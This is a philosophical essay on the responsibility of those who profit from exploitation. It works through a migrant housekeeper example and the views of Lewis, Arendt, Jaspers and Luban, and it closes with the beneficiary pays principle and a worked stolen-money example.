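# Profiting from an Exploitative System: Moral Responsibility, Complicity and Individual Choice

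## Profit, blame and duty in an exploitative system

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of another person's weak position. People can exploit someone who agrees to the bargain and even gains from it. The exploiter is often not the only one who profits. Relatives, shareholders, heirs and shoppers can all benefit when someone drives a hard bargain with a worker who is in no position to refuse. Philosophers call anyone who gains from a wrong a beneficiary of it, whether or not that person helped cause it. They disagree about whether beneficiaries bear responsibility for the wrong, and about what "responsibility" means in this context.

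Malmqvist and Szigeti, in *Exploitation and Joint Action* (2019), use a story about domestic work to distinguish the different ways of profiting. A woman leaves her native country to escape poverty. In her new country she needs money for food and rent but has few ways to earn a living. An elderly man offers to pay her to keep his house. He tells her openly that the work will be hard and the pay very modest, and she knows that he can dismiss her whenever he likes. She accepts because she has nothing better, and the man spends much less than he would on any other domestic help.

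The man has an adult son, and the story has three versions. In the first, the fortunate son lives elsewhere, and his father gives him the large sum he has saved. The son never asked for money, did not think his father had that much to spare, and does not know where it came from, but he is glad of it because he has expensive tastes and a modest income. In the second, the exacting son also lives elsewhere and repeatedly asks for money. When his father answers that the house costs too much to run, he replies, "Lower your costs then! I don't care how." The father hires the woman and gives his son what he saves, and the son takes it knowing very well where it comes from. In the third, the son at home suggested the woman to his father after hearing of her through a friend. He interprets between them, since she does not speak the local language, and eats the meals she cooks. His father alone sets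 her pay and tasks, but the son likes the arrangement and tells them both that he wants to keep it.

### Four questions about each son

Whether a son is "responsible" for the woman's treatment involves at least four questions: whether he helped bring it about, whether he is to blame for it, whether he owes her anything, and whether he must help change the conditions that left her without a better offer.

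Anyone who helped to bring something about has causal responsibility for it, and that settles little about fault. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but he may well not be blameworthy, which is to say a fitting target of resentment, reproach or guilt. A slight change to the exacting son's story has the same effect. Suppose that his father had never mentioned household costs, and that the son had simply asked for help with his rent. His request would still have prompted the hiring, though he could hardly have foreseen it. (As Malmqvist and Szigeti tell the story, he could and should have foreseen it, and they judge him complicit.)

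The question of what a son owes the woman concerns remedial duty. The political philosopher David Miller introduced the term for a special duty to put a bad situation right, one that falls on particular people rather than equally on everybody. Miller named four facts that can single a person out: being morally responsible for the situation, having helped cause it, sharing a tie of community with those who suffer from it, or simply being able to help. Other philosophers add a fifth, having benefited from the situation. According to the beneficiary pays principle, benefiting from an injustice can by itself create a remedial duty to its victims. Malmqvist and Szigeti regard moral responsibility as the least contentious of these grounds and benefit as perhaps the most contentious. They also distinguish remedial duties from the duties that any comfortable person may have towards any needy one.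 The fortunate son might owe the woman something merely because he is well off and she is not, but then he would owe it to plenty of other people too.

He is also the clearest case of one person for whom the four questions have different answers. He contributed nothing and knew nothing, so nobody can sensibly reproach him for how his father treated her. Yet Malmqvist and Szigeti think that once he learns where the money came from, he arguably acquires a duty to redress what happened. Whether he must also do something about the position of migrant women in general does not seem to depend on the gift. A neighbour who received none of the money lives under the same labour and immigration laws. If taking part in the ordinary life of that society is enough to create a duty to reform it, the neighbour has that duty too.

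### Why her agreement does not settle it

All of this assumes that the old man exploits the woman, and there is a reasonable case that he does not. She judges the job to be her best option, and he did not threaten her, deceive her or make her poor.

Malmqvist and Szigeti point out in *Exploitation and Remedial Duties* (2021) that most theories of exploitation share two conditions. The victim has no reasonable alternative to the deal, and the exploiter uses that fact to extract an excessive or otherwise inappropriate gain. Both conditions can hold even when the victim agrees to the deal and benefits from it. In their example, a hiker is dying of a snake bite, and another hiker has the antidote, which costs $10 in a shop, but asks $10,000 for it. The bitten hiker pays and lives. He is far better off than he would have been without the deal, but the seller has still exploited him.

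Pointing to mutual gain compares the victim's position with the wrong baseline. When a thief takes a bicycle, we measure the owner's loss against what the owner had before. When an employer turns down the best candidate because she is a woman, we measure her loss against what would have happened without the discrimination. By either measure, the hiker and the migrant worker lose nothing. They lose only in comparison with what they ought to have received, had the other party treated them properly.

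Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, illustrates the same point with numbers. Two people live off common land and earn 5 units each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other on a sweatshop contract. The worker now does all the work and gets 6, one unit more than before, while the owner does nothing and gets 100. An equal division of the same output would have given each of them 53. But the claim that the worker ought to have had more than 6 depends on some standard of what people owe each other, which can't be derived from the numbers alone.

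Consent raises a similar difficulty. The woman's agreement is good evidence that she prefers the job to her alternatives, but the man is taking advantage of those same alternatives.

A harder challenge is the non-worseness claim, which holds that dealing with someone cannot be worse than leaving them alone if one has a right to leave them alone, both sides gain and consent, and nobody else suffers. Defenders of sweatshops rely on much the same idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), most exploitation theorists doubt the claim because it implies that it is a mistake to blame a trader who sells generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. Malmqvist and Szigeti reply that such a deal also does relational harm, because the exploiter uses another person's weakness as leverage and so denies that person decent standing in the relationship. They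 think that if the seller of the antidote repented and returned the excess money, he would still owe an apology. But they concede that the material gain may sometimes outweigh this harm, so their reply only partly answers the challenge. The non-worseness claim concerns how wrong exploitation is compared with doing nothing, so someone could accept it and still hold that the old man exploits his housekeeper.

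### Three accounts of the wrong

On the most common account, exploitation is wrong because its terms are unfair. Testing fairness by an equal split of the gains seems to explain what is wrong with some low wages, but it fails in other cases. If an hour's work is worth $10 to an employer, and a worker who needs $2 to survive gets $3, the employer has taken $7 of the $8 that the two created together. But if a traveller lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water and values his life at a million dollars, he gets 99.9 per cent of the gain. An equal-split rule would make him the exploiter of the man who sold him the water.

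Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped much of the recent debate, proposed a different test, which compares the actual price with what the goods or labour would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke had earlier accepted the going market price as just, but thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. However, a competitive price can still seem exploitative. Vrousalis imagines a society with a great many women and few men, in which women do long hours of childcare for little money and men do little work for high pay. Every market clears and no one has a monopoly, yet the men still seem to exploit the women. Similarly, if enough people arrive in the housekeeper's position, the competitive wage for housework may not be much better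 than what the old man offered her.

Other philosophers think exploitation is wrong because it is disrespectful. Allen Wood and Ruth Sample, who draw on Kant, argue that the exploiter sees another person's need as a chance for profit and so fails to value that person properly. Sample gives particular weight to unmet basic needs. This fits the housekeeper well, since she took the job to eat and pay rent, but basic needs are a poor general test. Two very poor people who trade with each other may be unable to meet each other's needs and still do nothing wrong, and one rich man can cheat another over a yacht even though neither lacks basic needs.

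Vrousalis defends the third account, on which exploitation is a form of domination. The exploiter has power over someone, uses it to make that person serve him, and profits from the service. Vrousalis imagines a person stuck in a pit and a passer-by who could get her out at little cost, but will do so only if she pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. He argues that we recognise this as exploitation without knowing how she came to be in the pit or whether society distributes property justly. Domination also explains why a surgeon who earns a good living from treating liver disease need not exploit her patients, because a good surgeon uses her power to serve the patient's own ends. Richard Arneson objects that the account still relies on unfairness. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger, and unless the price is unfair it is hard to find anything wrong with the sale.

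The old man's conduct is wrong on all three accounts, but the remedies differ. A proper wage would resolve the complaint about terms. It might not satisfy Vrousalis, who holds that even a fair price can be exploitative if it leaves one party at the other's mercy, and the woman would still know that her employer could dismiss her at any moment.

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, raises a more basic doubt than which of the three to choose. Ferguson accepts that unfair terms are wrong unless something cancels the wrong, but argues that valid consent does cancel it. In Ferguson's example, the owner of an old smartwatch worth about $75 online considers offering it to a neighbour for $20, then gives it to her instead. Ferguson argues that if people may sell what they own for a fair price or give it away, they should also be able to accept an unfair price in between. Ferguson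 holds that the same is true of labour, so a worker who validly agrees to poor terms has waived her claim to better ones, and her employer does not wrong her.

On this view, exploitation is wrongful only if consent fails, whether through fraud, pressure that spoils a person's judgement, or coercion. Nobody lied to the housekeeper or rushed her, which leaves coercion. But on the definition Ferguson uses, a threat to walk away is coercive only if walking away would itself be wrong. If the man was not free to leave her as he found her, his offer carried an improper threat and her agreement does not excuse him. If he was free to do so, Ferguson concludes that he did her no wrong, however low the pay. And if their father did no wrong, the sons cannot have helped with one or gained from one.

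The smartwatch is an easier case, though, because its owner could have had the $75. The woman had no better offer to turn down, and the argument can take account of that only if we ask whether somebody owed her one. That question extends well beyond the old man. Ferguson limits the argument to single deals between an identifiable exploiter and an identifiable victim, and says that it does not straightforwardly apply to accounts that find exploitation in the economy as a whole.

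### One bargain and a whole system

An exploitative system is a lasting set of laws, markets and habits that regularly lets some people exploit others. Matt Zwolinski, in *Structural Exploitation* (2011), considers whether the wrong in sweatshops might lie in unjust political and economic institutions rather than in the dealings between a factory and its workers. McKeown, in *Global Structural Exploitation*, criticizes liberal theories of exploitation for paying too little attention to structure. Concern about structure is compatible with concern about individual dealings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation points out that a system which makes people vulnerable does not itself collect the profits, which go to particular people.

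Exploitation can happen without such a system, as it did between the two hikers. Someone can also profit from an injustice without exploiting anybody. In an example Zwolinski uses, an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the normal price to replace it. The builder has profited from a crime but has not taken unfair advantage of the owner. An employer can also behave well inside a bad system. If the old man had paid his housekeeper generously and promised her secure work, the next woman off the boat would still have faced the same lack of choices.

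The political theorist Iris Marion Young, whose ideas are behind much of this work, called this kind of pattern structural injustice. Jonathan Wolff discusses her definition in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). For Young, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while allowing others to dominate or giving them a wide range of opportunities. These processes are mostly ordinary ones in which many people pursue their own projects, often without coordinating, and together produce a structure that nobody intended. In one of Young's examples, low pay and a run of everyday circumstances bring Sandy, a single mother, to the edge of homelessness. Young distinguished such cases from wrongs that one individual does to another and from wrongs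 that come from specific policies of states or other powerful institutions.

Wolff accepts most of this, with some changes. He notes that a threat of harm is enough, even if the harm never occurs, but that not every structural harm is an injustice. Shoppers who move online, for example, may ruin a high street without wronging the shopkeepers. Wolff also agrees with critics who say that Young drew the line too sharply, since powerful people and companies sometimes build oppressive structures on purpose. An exploitative system can therefore have culprits. The housekeeper's predicament might be partly the work of employers who lobbied for cheap migrant labour, and partly the combined effect of thousands of households looking for affordable help. Each household's contribution may be so small that blaming anyone for it would seem odd. Wolff argues that even when nobody in particular is to blame,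 there may still be an injustice, and someone may still have a responsibility to repair it.

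## The view that only a person's own wrongdoing counts

Some injustices have no culprits, as Wolff argues, but others do, and we have to decide who they are. On the strictest view, people are responsible only for what they themselves did or culpably failed to do. Nobody becomes guilty by belonging to a family or a nation, or simply by receiving money. Lewis (1948) defends this view in *Collective Responsibility*. He thought it especially certain that no one can be morally responsible for another person's conduct, and he called the idea of group responsibility "barbarous".

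Lewis argues that if people could share guilt, one person would become morally worse because of somebody else's choice, which he finds "plainly preposterous". If we were all implicated in each other's acts, praise and blame would also fall on everyone equally, and we could no longer say that one person had acted better than another. Lewis had in mind contemporaries such as the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who taught that all human beings share in sin, but the argument works equally well against the claim that we are all guilty of sweatshops.

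People sometimes punish groups. A teacher who can't find the culprit punishes the whole class, and victorious states demand reparations that will burden children not yet born. Lewis accepted that such measures can be useful, but he denied that they are evidence of guilt, since the children plainly did nothing. A prime minister who accepts the blame for a colleague's mistaken policy may lose office, but in Lewis's view he is morally to blame only if he encouraged or condoned it, and then only for his own conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, sceptics about group blame still rely on two claims that come from Lewis and the sociologist Max Weber: that groups cannot form intentions and so cannot act, and that groups, as distinct from their members, cannot be blameworthy.

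### Many crimes instead of one

Lewis imagines a burglary led by a habitual criminal with the help of a reluctant novice. An acquaintance with a grudge against the owner has given them useful information, someone else covers their escape, and a receiver disposes of the stolen goods. Lewis argues that "it is not one crime that we have but many", and that each person is guilty in proportion to his own part, although it is natural to say that they share the responsibility for the burglary. The acquaintance could be the worst of the five even if the law never catches up with him.

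The receiver profits without doing anything to the victim directly. On Lewis's account, he is guilty because he knowingly handles stolen goods, and profiting alone would not make him guilty. Suppose he gives some of the money to a daughter who knows nothing about his trade. She has gained from a burglary but is guilty of nothing. The fortunate son, whose father sent him the money saved on the housekeeper's wages, is in the same position. The exacting son is guilty of telling his father to cut costs without caring how, and the son at home is guilty of suggesting the woman and encouraging the arrangement. Neither is guilty of their father's decision to pay her so little.

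Lewis reasoned in the same way about social injustice. The philosopher Gomperz had argued that when a poor woman steals a loaf for her starving children, society is as responsible as she is, because it failed to provide for her. Lewis answered that "society" is an abstraction and cannot be guilty. The woman alone is to blame for the theft, if anyone is, and her circumstances lessen her guilt or remove it. Other people are to blame for letting her remain in desperate need, each in proportion to what they could have done about it.

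So the strict view is more demanding than it first sounds, because it also covers failures to act. But Lewis also warned that one person can usually do little about poverty unless many others cooperate and agree on difficult economic questions. He thought it foolish to infer an equal amount of wickedness from the scale of poverty or unemployment.

The weakest part of Lewis's position is its treatment of ignorance. He held that people are morally guilty only for conduct they themselves considered wrong. A factory owner who has never doubted that poor women should be grateful for any wage would then be innocent, and his complacency would protect him from blame. Elsewhere in the paper, Lewis says only that we may not hold *unavoidable* ignorance against people. That is a better rule, since it is often easy to find out where one's money comes from.

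### The cog in the courtroom

The political theorist Hannah Arendt reached a similar position after reporting on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. In her 1964 lecture *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, reprinted by The Montréal Review in 2023, she argues that guilt and innocence make sense only for individuals. In post-war Germany she had watched innocent people tell each other how guilty they felt, while hardly any of the criminals showed remorse. She thought these confessions had sheltered the criminals, because "where all are guilty, no one is". In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), a reply to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she makes the same complaint about white American liberals who confessed to feeling guilty about the treatment of black people.

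Taken literally, the slogan is false. All five people in Lewis's burglary are guilty, and each is still guilty of something in particular. The slogan is true of guilt unconnected to any act, because nothing then distinguishes a camp guard from a schoolchild. Anyone who says that all consumers are guilty of exploitation has the same problem until they can say what each consumer did.

Arendt was just as critical of the opposite excuse. Many defendants in the post-war trials pleaded that they had been small cogs in a large machine, and she conceded that this was partly true. Political scientists describing how a government works have to treat its officials as cogs, each of whom could be replaced without changing the system. They want to know whether the system is good or bad, and for that purpose they can correctly say that if one official had refused, another would have done the job. Arendt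 thought this was true of everyone in Nazi Germany except Hitler.

A criminal trial, by contrast, judges an individual rather than a system or a historical trend. The judges ask whether he committed the crime and why. Even if anybody in his place would have done the same, that is irrelevant to their question, though it may tell us something about how much difference his choice made. Arendt adds that a defendant who could plead as the representative of a system would really become a scapegoat. Eichmann seems to have wanted this, since he proposed to hang himself in public and take all the sins upon himself.

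Suppose the defendant still answers that the system did it and he was only a cog. The judges then ask, "And why, if you please, did you become a cog", or remain one? The system explains how he became replaceable, but not why he took the post or kept it. He cannot simply pass the blame on either, because saying who gave him his orders names another possible defendant.

The system still matters as part of the circumstances. Arendt compares it with poverty, which judges may count in an offender's favour without treating it as an excuse. She accepts that complete powerlessness excuses people from taking responsibility for the world, and she applies this to Germans who withdrew from public life without rebelling, but she would not extend it to those who took part. She also objects to the word "obedience" for adults. She argues that an adult who obeys a government, unlike a child who obeys, is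 supporting it, and that we should therefore ask a former official why he supported the regime.

*The Criminal State and German Responsibility* is the English version of a 1965 conversation between the philosopher Karl Jaspers and Rudolf Augstein, the publisher of the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Augstein described a senior official in the transport ministry who is asked for freight cars that will carry Jews to be gassed. The request reaches him by chance, and he supplies the cars, as any other civil servant probably would have. Augstein asked whether this man was guiltier than the majority of the people, and worried that a society might punish a few such men to feel rid of its own guilt.

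On Arendt's view, guilt refers to what people did, not to what they might have done, so the official is guilty and an equally willing colleague in the next office is not. Only luck separates them, which is a real problem for the view. Its defenders can reply that although the colleague may be no better a man, he has not helped to kill anyone.

Arendt's question of why someone became or remained a cog is also easier to put to an official than to a shopper, because an official can resign from a ministry but hardly anyone can stop buying clothes. It still makes sense to ask someone why he kept a particular investment, or why he went on demanding lower prices from a particular supplier.

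### Liability without guilt

Lewis and Arendt both thought that innocent people can still have responsibilities. Lewis says that we are all responsible for one another in the sense that we have duties towards each other, and that most of our duties are of this kind. Arendt thought that every government takes on political responsibility for its predecessors' acts, and every nation for its past. When Napoleon said that he assumed responsibility for everything France had done since Louis the Saint, she thought he was only stating a basic fact of political life, somewhat emphatically. People are born into this responsibility, and it does not make them guilty.

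Jaspers (1947), whom the Nazis had forced out of his professorship at Heidelberg in 1937, had already drawn finer distinctions in *The Question of German Guilt*. In these lectures, addressed to Germans who were facing accusations from almost the whole world, he separated four kinds of guilt.

| Kind of guilt | What it concerns | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Acts that break clear laws and allow objective proof | A court | Punishment |
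| Political | The deeds of the state to which one belongs | The victor, at home or abroad | Liability, reparations, loss of power or rights |
| Moral | One's own deeds, including those done under orders | One's own conscience, in conversation with close friends | Penance and renewal |
| Metaphysical | Failing to do everything one could against wrongs that one witnessed or knew about | God | A humbler sense of oneself |

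"Guilt" is a misleading word for political guilt, which falls even on citizens who opposed the regime. Jaspers says it makes them liable for the consequences without making them criminals or moral wrongdoers. He told Augstein that most Germans had not made clear to themselves that they lived in a criminal state, and that in most cases he spoke only of political liability. Even a German who had resisted Hitler could have to help pay reparations. Similarly, citizens of the housekeeper's new country might have to pay, through their taxes, to repair the effects of its labour laws, even if they had never employed anyone. But this liability comes from belonging to the state that did the wrong, so it gives no reason for a shopper to compensate workers in a foreign factory if the shopper's own government had nothing to do with their treatment.

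Jaspers mostly agrees with Arendt about moral guilt. He says that crimes remain crimes when someone orders them, and that danger or blackmail can only mitigate the guilt. He also counts small acts of negligence and convenient adaptation as moral failings, because they help to create the conditions for political crimes. But he thinks people can morally judge each other only in a close and charitable relationship, whereas Arendt thinks the fear of judging others was a large part of what had gone wrong.

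Metaphysical guilt does not fit the strict view. Jaspers thought that someone who survives by not making a hopeless attempt to prevent a murder, in which he would have died, bears a kind of guilt for surviving. Lewis, who measured guilt by what we could reasonably expect of a person, would have to call the survivor's feeling of guilt a mistake. Jaspers partly agrees, since he says that we cannot adequately understand this guilt in legal, political or moral terms.

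### Staying on to prevent worse

Many former officials of the Third Reich had a subtler defence than the cog plea. They said they had stayed in their posts to prevent worse things from happening, and that people who withdrew had thought only of their own consciences.

Arendt pointed out that the men who argued this way had rarely conspired against Hitler. Most were civil servants whose expertise the regime needed. She thought that people who choose a lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil, and that the Nazis made use of this. They introduced measures against the Jews gradually, and at each step people accepted them, arguing that refusing to cooperate would make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible. She also rejected the claim that the people who withdrew had been irresponsible. She argued that if enough others had done the same, the regime would have lost the support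 it depended on.

In his 2021 article *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, Luban tested these claims against the careers of two government lawyers. He reasoned that if officials could do real good by staying in their posts even under Hitler, then Arendt must also be wrong about less repressive governments.

Count Helmuth James von Moltke came from a famous military family and never joined the Nazi Party. In 1939 he became an adviser on international law to German military intelligence, and he spent most of his time there trying to make the army comply with that law. That November he argued against twenty-five colleagues over an economic warfare measure, lost, took the matter to his chief and won. In 1941 he alone opposed a decree on the Jews, against twenty-four others, and delayed it for a while. The same year he stopped a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier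 killed. He often failed, however. Hitler's 1942 order to shoot captured commandos went ahead despite his objections.

None of this gave Moltke a clear conscience. In an October 1941 letter he asked his wife whether he became guilty by knowing what was happening in Poland and Russia and still drinking tea in his heated flat. Luban identifies this with Jaspers's metaphysical guilt. Moltke also organised a secret circle that made plans for Germany after Hitler, and the regime executed him in January 1945.

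Luban finds that Moltke's legal work did not contribute to wrongdoing. Moltke's job allowed him to obstruct crimes, and he objected openly. His family name, sympathetic superiors and an agency that kept its staff files from the Gestapo also gave him unusual protection. Luban calls such room for manoeuvre *Spielraum*, and he thinks that Moltke made some of it himself. When his colleagues outvoted him, Moltke appealed to his superiors and sometimes persuaded them, and Luban suggests that these successes gave his arguments more weight.

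Bernhard Lösener is a much more doubtful case. He joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and later became the Interior Ministry's legal expert on Jews. In September 1935 he helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws, which reduced German Jews to second-class status. Party radicals wanted the laws to cover anyone with one Jewish great-grandparent. Lösener fought for a definition that generally required three Jewish grandparents, and he later claimed to have spared as many as 100,000 people of partly Jewish descent. But he also drafted a proposal to sterilise all half-Jews. He defended it as a compromise that would save them from death, and said he and his superior had first satisfied themselves that the operations were technically impossible. Shortly before Christmas 1941 he learned of the mass murder of deported German Jews near Riga, and he asked for a transfer. He started his new job fifteen months later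 and carried on with his official business until then.

Luban gives several reasons to distrust Lösener's figures. They came from race registries and census counts, and a favourable classification on paper did not guarantee anyone's safety. Lösener also credited himself with persuading Himmler to spare 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages, though Himmler may have had other reasons. If the war had gone on, the regime would almost certainly have turned on the half-Jews as well. Lösener was sure that a fanatic would have replaced him, but his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, was partly on his side and might not have chosen one. Lösener's battles were occasional, and he said little about what he did during the rest of his roughly ten years in the post.

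Luban still grants that Lösener may have saved thousands of people by staying, and that staying may have been the right choice. But he does not think the rescues cancel the harm. Even if someone else would have drafted the same clauses, Lösener was the one who helped to draft them. Luban judges both careers partly by a method for grading complicity from the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. Under that method, Lösener's intention to soften the laws counts in his favour, while his belief in much of the party's programme counts against him.

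Luban concludes that staying can be right for someone who keeps trying to prevent particular harms and has enough room and allies to succeed. He agrees with Arendt that someone without these should leave. He also warns against saving one's objections for a more important occasion, which may never come. His objection to Arendt's advice is that a regime would collapse if everyone went home, but very few people will.

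Two cases can refute the claim that staying always corrupts people, but they cannot show how often it does, and Luban himself says that neither man was representative. Lösener may not even be a clear exception. Luban believes that Lösener kept his moral judgement, but Lösener offered sterilisation as a tactical concession and went on working at the same desk after he knew about the murders. That looks much like the corruption Arendt described.

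The son at home could make the same plea on a smaller scale, saying that his father would treat the housekeeper worse without him there to interpret. To be convincing, he would have to show that he had pressed for better pay or easier work for her and had some chance of getting it, but in the story he tells them both that he likes things as they are. His meals also weaken his plea, because someone who gains from staying has a motive to overrate the good he does there.

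## The view that benefiting itself creates a duty

The receiver's daughter in Lewis's burglary example is guilty of nothing, because she took the money without knowing where it came from. Defenders of the beneficiary pays principle agree with Lewis about that, but they think that once she learns the truth, she owes the householder something and does wrong if she keeps everything.

Butt claims in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014) that involuntary gains from a wrong can create a duty to its victims, though they don't always. The duty is not a penalty, and recipients can't be blamed for receiving a benefit they didn't choose. They can be blamed only for choosing to keep it.

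The title of Butt's article comes from the philosopher David Hume. A contractor repaired Hume's house without his consent and billed him for it. Hume argued in court that if he had to pay, tradesmen could go about Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and charging the owners. Butt agrees that nobody should be able to do business like that. But the contractor chose to spend his own time and money in the hope of payment, whereas the victim of a theft did not choose the loss.

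### An island and a hedge

Butt first defended the principle in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), where he proposed adding benefit to David Miller's list of facts that can make a particular person responsible for remedying a bad situation. In his example, four people each live on a quarter of an island and need 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos. B, C and D work less and grow just enough. D secretly tries to divert the underground river to her own plot but mistakenly sends the water to B, who harvests 400 kilos. C and D get nothing, and D kills herself. C will die unless somebody gives her 200 kilos.

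Neither A nor B caused the disaster, and no tie of community connects them to C. The only one of Miller's grounds for responsibility that remains is the ability to help, and A has the most to spare. Butt finds it objectionable to make A provide the help. B gained from what ruined C, and she could hand over 200 kilos and still have what she grows in a normal year. The story supports the principle less firmly than it first seems to, because A's surplus comes from long days of work, and a reader may want to spare A for that reason without thinking that B's gain matters in itself.

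His later example avoids this problem. Two neighbours have unruly hedges. While one is on holiday, the other leaves £1,000 and a note asking a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, so the topiarist cuts the absent neighbour's hedge instead. The absent neighbour had meant to order the same peacock at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home and is delighted. When his neighbour knocks, he opens the door with an envelope of cash for the topiarist. She explains what happened and asks for the envelope.

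Butt reports that some listeners find it obvious that the man in this story must hand over the envelope, while others strongly deny it. To those who think that paying would be kind but not a duty, he offers an example from the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, in which a man sitting beside a swimming pool could lift out a drowning child with one hand and does not bother. Murphy thinks that the man violates nobody's rights but is still "a piece of moral slime". Anyone who thinks something similar, if milder, about the neighbour who keeps his envelope already accepts most of what Butt wants. They may still object to courts making people pay for benefits they never asked for. Butt therefore offers a modified principle, on which people can be blameworthy for failing to give up such benefits, whether or not anyone may force them to. This principle is easier to accept, but it helps a victim less when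 the beneficiary refuses to pay.

### Why keeping the gain might be wrong

Examples show that some people share the intuition, but do not explain it. Butt explains it by arguing that we are inconsistent if we condemn a wrong and then refuse to undo its effects because we like them. He imagines someone who tells a child that the neighbourhood bully was wrong to throw the child's ball over the fence, says he wishes it had not happened, and refuses to give the ball back.

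People often condemn crimes without paying to repair the harm, and nobody accuses them of inconsistency. According to Butt, the beneficiary is different because he can bring the world closer to one in which the wrong never happened and still be no worse off than he would have been in that world. A passer-by who bought the child a new ball would end up worse off. The argument therefore gives the beneficiary no reason to pay more than he gained.

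Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* (2014), focus on the gains themselves. In their main example, a fifty-year-old man settling his late father's estate discovers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. His life has gone much better as a result. The next candidate on the waiting list became a mechanic, was in and out of jail, and has been unhappy. The man did nothing wrong and can't give back an education. Goodin and Barry argue that he should give up the cash value it had for him, and that he now does wrong if he keeps it.

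Suppose a fire has destroyed the waiting list, so the man knows only that one of 1,000 rejected applicants should have had his place. Goodin and Barry think he must still give up the money, even though it is unclear who should get it. Or suppose ten students got in through bribes and only one applicant lost a place. They think all ten should give up what they gained, although the total would compensate the victim many times over. The surplus could pay for measures against bribery. They compare this with laws that confiscate the proceeds of crime whether or not anyone can find the victims.

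Conversely, if the man was miserable at Harvard and gained little from it, he owes little, however badly the other candidate's life went. Goodin and Barry suggest that the public should cover the rest of the loss, because the beneficiary has no more reason than anyone else to pay beyond what he gained.

Their argument gives a beneficiary a reason not to keep the money, but less reason to give it to one victim in particular. Duus-Otterström (2017) tries to supply that reason in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*. Suppose Ada steals $100 from Bob, gives it to Clare, who knows nothing of the theft, and disappears. David, a stranger to all of them, has lost $100 in a different theft. Everyone is comfortably off. If Clare should give up the money, why should it go to Bob rather than David?

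Suppose that Ada found Bob annoying and wanted to humble him by giving his money to the person he liked least. Clare defeats this plan if she pays Bob, but not if she pays David, because Bob is then still $100 poorer, as Ada intended. Duus-Otterström builds on Tom Parr, who argues that it is bad when immoral plans succeed and that goods are therefore "morally tainted" when a wrongdoer meant the recipient to have them. Goodin and Barry disagree, because they think a father's guilty intentions do not pass to his son along with the benefits. But Duus-Otterström can accept that Clare is untainted and still say she has a reason to frustrate Ada's plan.

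The argument from plans applies only where the wrongdoer had a plan of this sort. A clothing firm that pays its workers badly usually wants a profit, and the low prices its customers enjoy are a side effect. Shoppers who compensated the workers would not defeat any plan the firm had to benefit its customers. Duus-Otterström has a second argument, based on what he calls weak restitution. He thinks both arguments differ from the familiar rule that property must go back to its rightful owner.

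The cases so far involve people who could not help benefiting. Avia Pasternak has argued that those who could have refused owe more. Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* (2019), describes Pasternak's example of a company that knowingly contracts with a factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. If the factory can't pay full compensation, Pasternak thinks it reasonable to make the company pay more than it gained from the deal. She argues that people have a duty to victims not to benefit from the wrong done to them, and that the company broke this duty by accepting the benefit. On this view, the exacting son, who took the savings knowing where they came from, would owe the housekeeper more than his brother in the first version, even if both received the same amount.

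### A stolen hundred

A simple example makes the arguments easier to compare. A thief steals 100, gives it to a friend as a present and disappears. The friend spends 40 before she learns where the money came from. She has 60 left, but she may owe the owner a different amount, because her gain also depends on what the other 40 did for her.

| How she spent the 40 | What it was worth to her | Her total gain | Loss left over |
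|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries she would have bought anyway | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| A concert she would not have paid full price for | 25 | 85 | 15 |
| Drinks for strangers, which she did not enjoy | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The groceries saved her 40 of her own money, so she can return the full 100 and be no worse off than if the thief had never come. If she went to the concert, returning 100 would leave her 15 worse off. Butt would have her pay up to her gain but no more, and Goodin and Barry start from the same figure because they measure the benefit by its value to the recipient. The owner bears the amount in the last column unless the thief is found or the public pays.

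Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, reach similar sums by different reasoning. They start with the owner's claim to the whole 100. If the friend has innocently made plans around the money, so that full repayment would leave her worse off than if she had never received it, this "change of position" can weaken or even remove the claim. Lawyers use the same defence when someone spends a mistaken payment in good faith. But Barry and Wiens would deny the defence to a friend who suspected something while she was spending, so she would owe the full 100 whatever she bought.

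Goodin and Barry, too, think that a person can owe something on mere suspicion. If the friend thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody stole the money, one reasonable solution is for her to give up 30 per cent of her gain. They also think she should take reasonable steps to find out whether it was stolen.

Suppose the theft made the owner miss a rent payment, and his landlord charged him 20. None of these accounts requires the innocent friend to cover the fee, because it adds nothing to her gain. If she had known about the theft when she accepted the present, Pasternak's argument could make her liable for 120. If the owner's insurer has already repaid him in full, Butt's argument no longer gives her a reason to pay him, because he is not worse off anymore. Goodin and Barry would still want her to give up the money. The argument from plans does not settle how much she owes, but if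 the thief chose her to spite the owner, she has an extra reason to repay the owner rather than the victims of other thefts.

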